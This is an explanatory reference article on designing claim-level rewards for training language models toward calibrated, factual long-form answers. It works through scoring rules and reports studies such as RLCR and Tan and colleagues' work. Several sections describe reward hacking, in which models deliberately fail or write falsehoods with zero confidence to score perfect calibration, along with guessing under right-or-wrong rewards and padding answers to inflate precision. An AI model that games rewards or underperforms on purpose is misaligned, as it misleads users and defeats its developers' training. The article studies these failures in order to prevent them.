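# Claim-level rewards for training calibrated, factual long-form answers

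## What a claim-level reward is and what it has to achieve

A claim-level reward is a training score for language models that grades a long answer one factual statement at a time. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers commonly refine language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring program gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Mathematics answers are easy to score because the program can check the final answer against a key. A biography or a medical explanation is harder to score because it has no single final answer and contains dozens of statements, some well grounded and others guesses.

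The unit of scoring is the claim, or atomic claim, a single statement that someone can check on its own. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used this unit to grade biographies by ChatGPT and two other systems. Human annotators split each biography into claims and looked them up in Wikipedia. A ChatGPT biography held 34.7 claims on average, and Wikipedia supported about 58% of them. Around 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported material, so even a single sentence was often too coarse a unit. Precision, the share of claims that are correct, fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and claims late in a biography were wrong more often than claims near the start. Those systems are old now, but this unevenness is the reason to score claims separately.

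### One biography, one training step

Suppose a model is writing a short biography of an invented botanist, Elena Marsh, and has five claims it could include. Each has a probability p of being correct, given the information the model has.

| Claim | p |
|---|---|
| She was a botanist | 0.95 |
| She was born in Scotland | 0.9 |
| She studied at Edinburgh | 0.7 |
| She was born in 1931 | 0.4 |
| She won the Linnean Medal | 0.1 |

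In the training step, the model first writes the biography. In methods that train confidence as well as correctness, it also states a confidence c, between 0 and 1, for each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) has the model reason first, then list its claims with its confidence in each. In the paper's illustration, an unverified date in a biography gets 0.3.

That list already consists of claims. When the answer is ordinary prose, a second language model has to extract them, as in the training system described in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025). The system then runs a web search for each claim, and a language model checks whether the results support it. The verdict is the label z, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. (Checkers make mistakes, but we assume for now that this one does not.) Training cannot continue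 until the verdicts are in, so slow checking is an obstacle. The existing checker, VeriScore, took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

Liu and Wang then combine the verdicts into one number by summing z − ε over all the claims, where ε is a fixed penalty per claim, 0.6 in their main experiments. Suppose the Marsh biography contains all five claims, and the checker confirms the botanist, Scotland and Edinburgh claims but rejects the birth year and the medal. The reward is 3 − 5 × 0.6 = 0. A biography with only the three confirmed claims would have earned 3 − 3 × 0.6 = 1.2.

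The scoring program computes the reward from z and c alone, because nobody can observe the probability p. The design problem is to choose a reward that is highest, on average, when the model sets c equal to p. For a single claim, a proper scoring rule has this property.

### Turning the reward into an update

Most of the work in this area uses one or both of two training methods. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four biographies of Marsh earn 1.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.55, and the differences are +0.65, +0.25, −0.35 and −0.55. Standard GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each answer. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage,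 as *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) explains, so the update treats "born in Scotland" and "won the Linnean Medal" alike when they appear in the same biography. GRPO also learns only from the answers the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) stresses this point about confidence scores, since the reward can't reinforce a score of 0.4 if none of the sampled answers contain it.

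Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no reward during the update. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference point. What the model learns therefore depends on how the designer builds the pairs. Chen and colleagues used DPO as a baseline, sampling ten answers per prompt and taking the pair with the widest gap in precision. They required the two lengths to differ by no more than about 10%, because more factual answers tend to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn to prefer short answers. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) kept the text of both answers identical and varied only the confidence number after each sentence, so the model could learn only about confidence. The preferred version carried the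 fact-checker's scores, and the rejected one carried different numbers chosen at random.

### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is how often the model is right. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of claims that are correct at that confidence. A model can have either without the other, and researchers use three measures to distinguish them.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups claims into bins by stated confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin. It then averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims. The Brier score is the squared difference between confidence and correctness, (c − z)², averaged over claims. Lower is better, and confident errors add the most to it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with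 ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means confidence separates the two groups completely.

The table compares three ways of stating confidence across many hypothetical biographies like Marsh's, each containing all five claims. Accuracy is 61% in every row because the average p is 0.61.

| Habit | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| c equals p for each claim | 0 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
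| c is 0.61 for every claim | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| c is 1 for every claim | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Giving every claim a confidence of 0.61 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader find the false claim about the medal. Liu and Wang say they put more weight on AUROC because ECE, and to a lesser extent the Brier score, has this weakness. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged while badly misleading a reader who took the numbers literally.

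The bottom row is close to what ordinary training produces. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several passages. With a reward for correctness alone, it reached 63.0% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that stated a confidence near 1 for every question would get about the same figures, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. When the reward also scored the stated confidence, accuracy was 62.1%, ECE 0.03 and AUROC 0.69, so this model's confidence, unlike the first model's, gives readers some warning of its errors.

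### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

The obvious reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this reward. An abstention, such as "I don't know", always scores 0. There are finitely many candidate answers and one of them is correct, so at least one must have a probability above zero, however unsure the test-taker is. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, so it is better than abstaining.

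The proof is about benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, but it depends only on the values of the score, so a training reward with the same values has the same best policy. Damani and colleagues address training directly, arguing that such a reward gives a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and an abstention as little as an error.

Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made more than three and a half times as many errors. A penalty for errors, tied to a confidence threshold, can remove the advantage of guessing.

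Scoring each claim separately does not solve the problem. If each correct claim about Marsh earns 1 and each incorrect one 0, a biography with all five claims has an expected reward of 3.05, compared with 2.55 for one that stops after Edinburgh. The medal adds 0.1 on average, so the best policy includes it, along with any other invention that has some chance of being true. A penalty of ε per claim changes this, because each claim then adds p − ε on average. With ε at 0.6, the birth year lowers the expected reward by 0.2 and the medal lowers it by 0.5. But the reward still doesn't depend on c, so a model could write "confidence 1" beside every claim without being penalized for it.

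In practice, rewarding only correctness can raise a model's confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, during GRPO training on mathematics with a reward for correctness only. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model got better at the problems, but its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. The experiment used short final answers, so each confidence score referred to a single answer rather than to the many claims in a long one.

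### Why one score per answer is too coarse

All-or-nothing grading of a whole biography has a different fault, in that it doesn't distinguish mostly supported answers from mostly unsupported ones. It gives 0 to both answers in an example from Min and colleagues, although one has 66.7% of its claims supported and the other 10%. For Marsh, if the five claims are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is about 2.4%. Nearly every five-claim biography would score 0, and a GRPO group in which every answer scores 0 has no reward differences to learn from. The policy with the highest expected reward would be to write only that she was a botanist. Researchers still use binary rewards for long answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) trains one of its comparison models with a binary reward and another with a reward computed from the verified claims.

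The share of correct claims is a finer score, but it is still one number for the whole text. Two biographies with three correct claims out of five both get 0.6, whichever claims are wrong. If that is above the group's average, the update reinforces the false medal together with the true birthplace. Over many samples, biographies with the false medal will tend to score lower, so the training signal is still there but noisy. Adding claim scores into one total does not remove this noise unless the training method also applies each claim's score to the words that state it.

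A single stated confidence has the same limitation. Liu and Wang built their method around the objection that uncertainty varies from claim to claim, which a global estimate cannot express. For the Marsh biography, an honest global estimate of the share of correct claims would be 0.61, which is too low for the claim about her profession and far too high for the claim about her medal.

### Correct, detailed and honest about doubt

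A reward for long answers has to make the model correct, detailed enough to be useful, and honest about how uncertain each claim is. Models do not do the last of these well by default. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models in late May 2026 on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key reference missing, and recorded unprompted hedges such as "I think" or "might". Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, so readers could have learned little from it about which answers to trust. The study covers only short answers and no proprietary models, and it did not count weaker qualifiers such as "likely" as hedges. Its instruction to answer "accurately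 and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging.

A reward that measures only some of these aims works against the others. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding precision alone shortened the answers, since it is far easier to produce one correct fact than fifty without an error. In the Marsh example, the answer with the highest expected precision contains only the claim that she was a botanist. Including all five claims raises the expected number of correct claims from 0.95 to 3.05, but it also raises the expected number of errors to 1.95. A reward for detail can also be exploited. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early model from Chen and colleagues called him an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but barely addressed the question, so they added a term for relevance and overall quality.

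Stating doubt can ease the conflict between precision and detail, because "possibly born in 1931" keeps a detail in the answer without presenting it as certain. But a reward that gives full marks only to firm statements discourages the word "possibly", and one that gives credit for any hedge encourages the model to hedge the botanist and Scotland claims too. Calibration also cannot replace the other aims. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states a confidence of 0 has a calibration error of zero.

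## Rewarding the confidence stated for a single claim

A scoring rule takes the stated confidence c and the label z for one claim and returns a number. The rule is proper if, for every possible p, the average score is best when c equals p. It is strictly proper if every other confidence does worse on average. Glenn Brier published one such rule, now called the Brier score, in 1950 to check forecasts given as probabilities. A forecaster may say "70% chance of rain", but we can observe only whether it rained. Training likewise provides z but not p.

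Once a model has written that Elena Marsh studied at Edinburgh, the claim is either true or false, as Damani and colleagues point out about answers in general. Giving the claim a confidence p of 0.7 means that 70% of the claims for which the model has equally good evidence are correct.

### The best confidence under the Brier and log scores

A minus sign turns the Brier score into a reward, −(c − z)², for which 0 is the best possible result. With probability p the claim is correct and the reward is −(1 − c)². With probability 1 − p it is wrong and the reward is −c². The expected reward is therefore

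−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

Multiplying out gives −p + 2pc − c², which is the same as

−(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't contain c, so the stated confidence doesn't affect it. The first term is 0 when c equals p and negative otherwise. For the Edinburgh claim, a stated confidence of 0.7 earns −0.21 on average, while 0.5 and 0.9 both earn −0.25.

The log score gives ln c for a correct claim and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected reward is

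p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

The slope of the average reward as c changes is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c). Setting it to zero gives p(1 − c) = c(1 − p), which simplifies to c = p. The slope is positive below that point and negative above it, so the point is a maximum. The Edinburgh claim earns an average of −0.61 at a stated confidence of 0.7, −0.69 at 0.5 and −0.76 at 0.9.

These are averages, and an honest confidence can score worse on a particular claim. If Marsh did study at Edinburgh, a model that said 1 scores better than one that said 0.7. Saying 0.7 scores better only over many claims of the same kind, 30% of which are false.

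### Why a linear score fails

A simpler penalty would be the plain distance between confidence and label, giving a reward of −|c − z|. It looks reasonable, because it also charges more for a confident error than for a hesitant one. But its expected value is

−p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = −p + (2p − 1)c

The expected reward is a straight line in c, so the best confidence to state is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below 0.5. For the Edinburgh claim, stating 1 earns −0.30 on average, while stating the honest 0.7 earns −0.42. A model trained to the optimum would state 1 for the profession, birthplace and university claims and 0 for the birth year and medal claims, so a reader could no longer tell that the university is much less certain than the profession.

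Researchers use rewards of this shape. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and that this penalty is not a proper score. The smoothing probably matters a good deal in practice. If the target is a success rate over several attempts, it can take values such as 0.6 or 0.75, so the reward pulls confidence towards 0 and 1 less strongly than it would with a single verdict.

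### What a confident error costs

The same stated confidence gives the best expected score under both the Brier and log scores, but they penalize other confidences by very different amounts. The table gives the penalty for a wrong claim.

| Stated confidence | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |

Raising the stated confidence in a wrong claim from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.17 to the Brier penalty but doubles the log penalty. The Brier score therefore gives a model little incentive to distinguish "very likely" from "practically certain", although a reader might act quite differently on the two. The log score separates them sharply, but its rewards are large and unsteady because one confident error can outweigh many well-judged claims in the same batch. At a confidence of exactly 1, a wrong claim has an infinite log penalty,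 which no training program can use.

The usual remedy is to clip extreme confidences, moving them slightly away from 0 and 1 before taking the logarithm. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) clip confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the largest possible penalty is 6.91. The reward no longer distinguishes 0.9995 from 1, but they argue that this hardly matters because clipping affects such a narrow range of confidences.

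The choice of scoring rule matters slightly more when the model can state only a few values. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the model chose a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divided by ten. They prove that under a proper rule, one of the two values on either side of p, the claim's chance of being correct, is always a best choice, but it need not be the nearer one. Under the Brier score, the best choice switches from 9 to 10 halfway, at p = 0.95. Under the clipped log score, it switches at about 0.978, because a wrong claim marked 10 is penalized three times as heavily as one marked 9. A model that follows the clipped log score perfectly will therefore say 9 for a claim with a 97% chance of being correct, even though 10 is nearer.

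### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe the log score as a betting game in which higher confidence is a larger bet. In their training, the model answers a question, the system freezes the answer, and the model then states its confidence in a separate step. Only the confidence step contributes to the update. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method than GRPO. They rescaled the reward to run from −1 to 1 and gave −3 to any output in the wrong format.

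The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. An answer counted as correct if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. The table compares the trained model with the same model before training and with two other ways of estimating confidence. One measures agreement among ten sampled answers, and the other uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations.

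| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's own statement | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or higher. Afterwards it used much more of the scale, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the probe did. Accuracy stayed the same because the answers were frozen. Calibration improved less fully on some other models. ECE fell from 0.533 to 0.148 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.321 to 0.092 on Gemma-2-9B, but the probe's ECE was lower still on both.

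The skill partly carried over to questions the model had not trained on. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE was about the same as before (0.293 against 0.282). The model had become better at giving its correct CommonsenseQA answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, but its stated confidence still didn't match its accuracy well.

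Freezing the answer is a limitation for long-form writing because the model learns how far to trust its claims but never learns to make better ones. A proper scoring rule on its own fails when the answer and the stated confidence are trained together.

### How a calibration score rewards deliberate errors

When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected Brier reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the claim is correct. This reaches its maximum of 0 when the claim is certainly correct or certainly wrong. The log score has the same two maxima. If the model writes that Elena Marsh was the first person on the Moon and gives the claim a confidence of 0, it earns a perfect score every time. If it writes that she was a botanist, with an honest confidence of 0.95, its Brier reward averages −0.0475. When the training update can change the claims as well as the confidences,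 the easiest way for the model to get a perfect score is to write falsehoods and give them a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues took the model that correctness-only training had brought to 63.0% accuracy on HotpotQA and trained it further with the Brier reward alone, applied to its whole output. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0. When they limited the update to the confidence and the written analysis leading up to it, accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. However, AUROC was only 0.53, so the confidences were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

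### Adding a reward for correctness

The natural repair is to pay for correctness as well. With equal weights the reward is z − (c − z)². A correct claim earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². Adding z doesn't affect the best confidence, because z contains no c. At c = p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises steadily with p, so a better claim always earns more than a worse one, and a deliberate falsehood earns the least.

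The weights matter, though. Suppose a designer wants more emphasis on calibration and doubles the Brier term, giving z − 2(c − z)². The expected reward at c = p becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

The best confidence is still p, but the expected reward is now negative for every p between 0 and 0.5. A deliberate falsehood stated with confidence 0 gets a reward of 0, so it scores better than an honest attempt at any claim with less than an even chance of being true. With an unclipped log term of equal weight, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for p below about 0.648. The table shows the expected rewards for the claims about Marsh when each is stated with honest confidence.

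| Claim | p | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Born in Scotland | 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Studied at Edinburgh | 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Born in 1931 | 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| Won the medal | 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Deliberate falsehood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

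If the model has to give a birth year for Marsh, the last two rewards are higher for an absurd year stated with confidence 0 than for 1931 stated with confidence 0.4, and the calibration figures would not show the problem.

Damani and colleagues chose the equal-weight Brier version and called the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). They proved that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when c equals the probability that the answer is correct. They also proved that when c is set this way for every answer, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

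The first part follows from the Brier derivation. The second depends on how the reward changes as p rises. Let λ be the payment for a correct answer, and let S(c, 1) and S(c, 0) be the calibration penalties for a correct and a wrong answer at confidence c. With honest confidence the expected reward is

λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0)

A small rise in p changes this in two ways, since it shifts the odds and also moves the stated confidence. The second effect vanishes: c = p is already the best confidence, and at the top of a curve a tiny step sideways gains or loses nothing. The slope that remains is λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0). The reward never falls as answers improve if, for every p,

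S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ

For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a payment of 1 is just enough. Doubling the penalty changes the left side to 2 − 4p, which exceeds 1 when p is below 0.25. In that range, the reward falls as the model's answer improves. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the reward rises but is still below the 0 that a deliberate falsehood earns, so the break-even point is 0.5.

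For the log score, the left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed reward for a correct answer is large enough. If confidences are clipped to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, the reward would have to be about 6.9 times the weight on the log term. With equal weights, this clipping prevents infinite values, but the reward is still far too small to remove the incentive to fail on purpose.

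### How RLCR performed

Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its own uncertainty in writing, and then stated a confidence. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions for training. From some questions they removed one or both of the two passages needed for the answer, so that the model would see questions it could not answer from the text.

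On HotpotQA, training with a reward for stated confidence as well as correctness gave an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for correctness alone, and accuracy was about one percentage point lower. The original model, before this training, had an ECE of 0.53 and an accuracy of 39.7%. In a separate training run on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%).

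For example, both models named the wrong person when asked a SimpleQA question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The model trained on correctness alone gave a confidence of 100 out of 100. The RLCR model wrote in its analysis that the name it gave was not well known in the field, and it stated a confidence of 0.25, so only its answer would warn a reader to check.

The models trained on HotpotQA also took six other tests, including trivia, science and mathematics, without further training.

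| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained on correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Trained with RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training on correctness alone made calibration on new tasks slightly worse than before training. RLCR halved the error, but its ECE of 0.21 is still large. On SimpleQA, where the RLCR model answered only 12.1% of questions correctly, its ECE was 0.34. On CommonsenseQA its ECE was 0.30, against 0.09 for the model trained on correctness alone. That model's lower error was a coincidence, because it was nearly always close to certain and about 91% of its answers there happened to be right. Its AUROC was only 0.50, against 0.73 for the RLCR model.

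The new reward accounts for most of the improvement. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty in writing, without changing its training, lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without the analysis, and it used fewer than half as many tokens.

They also tested whether the log term is as harmful in practice as in theory. In an artificial task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. It could also enter an invalid option, −1, with confidence 0. The log version learned to do this almost every time, which gave it an accuracy of 0 and a perfect ECE. The Brier version kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the log version's accuracy did not collapse. It was 59.5%, with an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than with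 the Brier term. Every question in that test came with both necessary passages, so the test might have missed a model that gave up only when passages were missing. Accuracy on the six other tests did not collapse either, averaging 53.6%.

### Three conditions for a reward that cannot be gamed

Tan and colleagues treat the problem more generally. They let the reward be any pair of functions, f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one, so that the payment for correctness can itself depend on the stated confidence. Their term for deliberately failing in order to be well calibrated is "confidence reward hacking", and they call a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

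1. Higher confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
2. The expected reward is best when c equals p.
3. With honest confidence, the expected reward rises as p rises.

The second condition implies the first, so a designer needs to check only the second and third. Doubling the Brier term breaks the third. When the third condition fails, the model would earn more at some success rate below its true one, and it can always lower its rate to that level. For example, if it could be right 40% of the time but would earn more at 20%, it can answer properly half the time and write gibberish the other half.

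All the rewards that meet the second condition share a simple structure. Imagine raising the stated confidence by a tiny amount from c. There has to be some quantity s(c), never negative, such that the reward for a correct answer rises in proportion to (1 − c)s(c) and the reward for a wrong answer falls in proportion to c·s(c). The expected gain is then

p(1 − c)s(c) − (1 − p)c·s(c) = (p − c)s(c)

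which is positive while c is below p and negative once c has passed it. The quantity s(c) works like the size of the stake at each level of confidence. It is a constant 2 for the Brier score. For the log score it is 1/(c(1 − c)), which becomes enormous near 0 and 1. For a reward that ignores confidence it is 0 everywhere, so honest confidence earns no less than any other but also no more, and Tan and colleagues classify that reward as only weakly non-hackable. (The same family of rewards can also come from averaging over abstention thresholds.)

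The third condition then only needs to be checked at a confidence close to 0, where a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. If it does, the same holds at every higher confidence, because f only rises with confidence and g only falls. Correctness plus one Brier term just meets this condition, because both answers earn 0. Doubling the Brier term violates it, because a correct answer marked 0 earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Damani and colleagues derived the same test for a fixed reward, which extends here to rewards that vary with confidence.

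### What models did under the flawed rewards

Tan and colleagues then trained small models under a range of rewards. Most of their runs used Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two sources removed at random, so some questions lacked one or both of the passages needed to answer them.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
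| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a calibration score alone, accuracy was close to zero on all four datasets. Correctness plus one Brier term was about as accurate as correctness alone. The doubled Brier reward reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model attempts only questions it is likely to get right. Some of its answers were "Unknown" with confidence 0. The log reward has a higher break-even point than the doubled Brier reward, and it reduced accuracy more at every difficulty level.

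Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can rise despite this kind of selective failure on hard questions if training also makes the model better at easy ones. A designer therefore has to measure accuracy on hard questions separately.

The theory was less reliable about when the failure would appear. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards drove accuracy to almost nothing. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier reward did no visible harm, even on hard problems, where accuracy was 31.9%, against 32.3% when only correctness was rewarded. Both rates are well below the break-even of 0.5. The model may have been able to tell which of those problems it would solve, or it may never have come across the strategy of failing on purpose during training. The experiments don't settle this, and the paper leaves it to future work.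 Damani and colleagues had already suggested that whether the failure appears depends on the data and the size of the model. A trial on one dataset can therefore miss a flaw that badly reduces accuracy on another.

A small enough weight makes the log score safe. Tan and colleagues set the minimum confidence to 1/202 (about 0.005) and multiplied the log term by about 0.19. This weight is just small enough that a correct answer receives at least as much reward as a wrong one at every permitted confidence. With this reward, accuracy on the depleted HotpotQA questions was 62.7%, 42.0% and 20.9%, almost the same as when only correctness was rewarded.

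Meeting the conditions did not guarantee good accuracy either. One reward that satisfies all three, called the Brier-log hybrid, got only 33.1% of the easy DeepMath problems right, compared with 53.1% for rewarding correctness alone, and fell behind by a similar proportion on the others. The conditions determine which policy earns the most reward on average, but a training run of ordinary length may not find that policy.

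### Choosing which way to err

No model learns to state p exactly, so it also matters how heavily a reward penalizes different errors, which depends on the stake s(c). If the stake is larger at high confidences, overshooting p loses more reward than undershooting it by the same amount, and a model that is unsure of p does better to aim low. If the stake is larger at low confidences, the reverse holds. The Brier score has a constant stake, so it penalizes both errors equally.

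Tan and colleagues arrange a series of rewards along this line, from overconfident to underconfident, all of them at least weakly non-hackable. The series starts with the reward for correctness only, followed by the "Overconfidence-k" rewards, correctness plus Brier, and the "Underconfidence-k" rewards. In both families, a larger k means a stronger tilt. The series ends with the Brier-log hybrid, which gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The table applies some of these rewards to the Edinburgh claim, whose p is 0.7, and shows the average loss from stating a confidence 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low.

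| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The models mostly followed this order. Tan and colleagues measured the gap between accuracy and average confidence, and found the most overconfidence under the correctness-only reward and progressively less towards the other end. The one exception was a Qwen 3 model on DeepMath-103K, which they attribute to a high rate of badly formatted answers. On BigMath, both the Brier reward and the hybrid at the "underconfident" end produced models close to calibrated. Since training on correctness starts from a strong bias towards overconfidence, a reward that leans the other way may only cancel that bias rather than make the model underconfident.

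In a biography or a medical explanation, a confident falsehood usually does more harm than an unnecessary "probably", so there is a reasonable case for a reward that favors underconfidence somewhat more than Brier does. The hybrid's losses on DeepMath are a reason not to go as far as the hybrid.

### From short answers to claims

These experiments used short answers, and nearly all attached one confidence to each answer. The questions were trivia, mathematics or reading tests, and a program could mark each answer right or wrong. None of the experiments involved long-form writing such as biographies. The algebra also applies to individual claims, provided each claim's confidence affects only that claim's score, but the evidence that training behaves as the algebra predicts comes from this much simpler setting.

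Bani-Harouni and colleagues came closest to testing this on claims, with an experiment on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several correct answers. The model listed every answer it knew and gave a confidence for each. Training with the log score lowered ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.69, while the share of listed answers that were correct stayed at about a quarter. A model trained only on single-answer questions also improved on these lists, to an ECE of 0.178. So a model can learn to give different confidences to different items in one response, although the confidences separated right items from wrong ones less well than they did on TriviaQA.

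Even there, the system had fixed the list before the model stated any confidence. In a long answer, the model also decides which claims to make. Under z − (c − z)², a claim marked with its honest confidence p adds p² on average, which is never negative. If the program adds up the scores, even the claim about Marsh's medal raises the total by 0.01 on average.

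## Combining the scores of many claims into one reward

A scoring rule can make it optimal for the model to state its confidence honestly on every claim and still reward a bad selection of claims, because the model also chooses which claims to include in a long answer.

Let v(p) be the average score of a claim whose probability of being correct is p, when the model states that probability honestly. If the program adds up the scores, a claim raises the reward whenever v(p) is above zero. If it averages them, a claim raises the reward only when v(p) is above the average score of the other claims. In both cases each stated confidence affects only its own claim's score, so once the model has chosen its claims, it still earns the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly. These two conditions determine which claims about Elena Marsh each rule rewards. The derivations below are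 original to this reference except where a source is named.

### Averages and counts of correct claims

For precision, v(p) is p, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more likely to be correct than the average claim already in the answer. The botanist claim alone therefore has the highest expected precision, 0.95. Adding the other claims in turn lowers it to 0.925 with Scotland, 0.85 with Edinburgh, 0.74 with the birth year and 0.61 with the medal.

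The same rule encourages padding when the model can't avoid an uncertain claim. If a user asks when Marsh was born, the answer has to contain a year, and an answer that gives only "1931" has an expected precision of 0.4. Adding "Marsh was a person" raises that to 0.7, and adding nine such statements instead of one raises it to 0.94, although the answer is no more useful. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical language model, calls this "redundancy-induced dilution".

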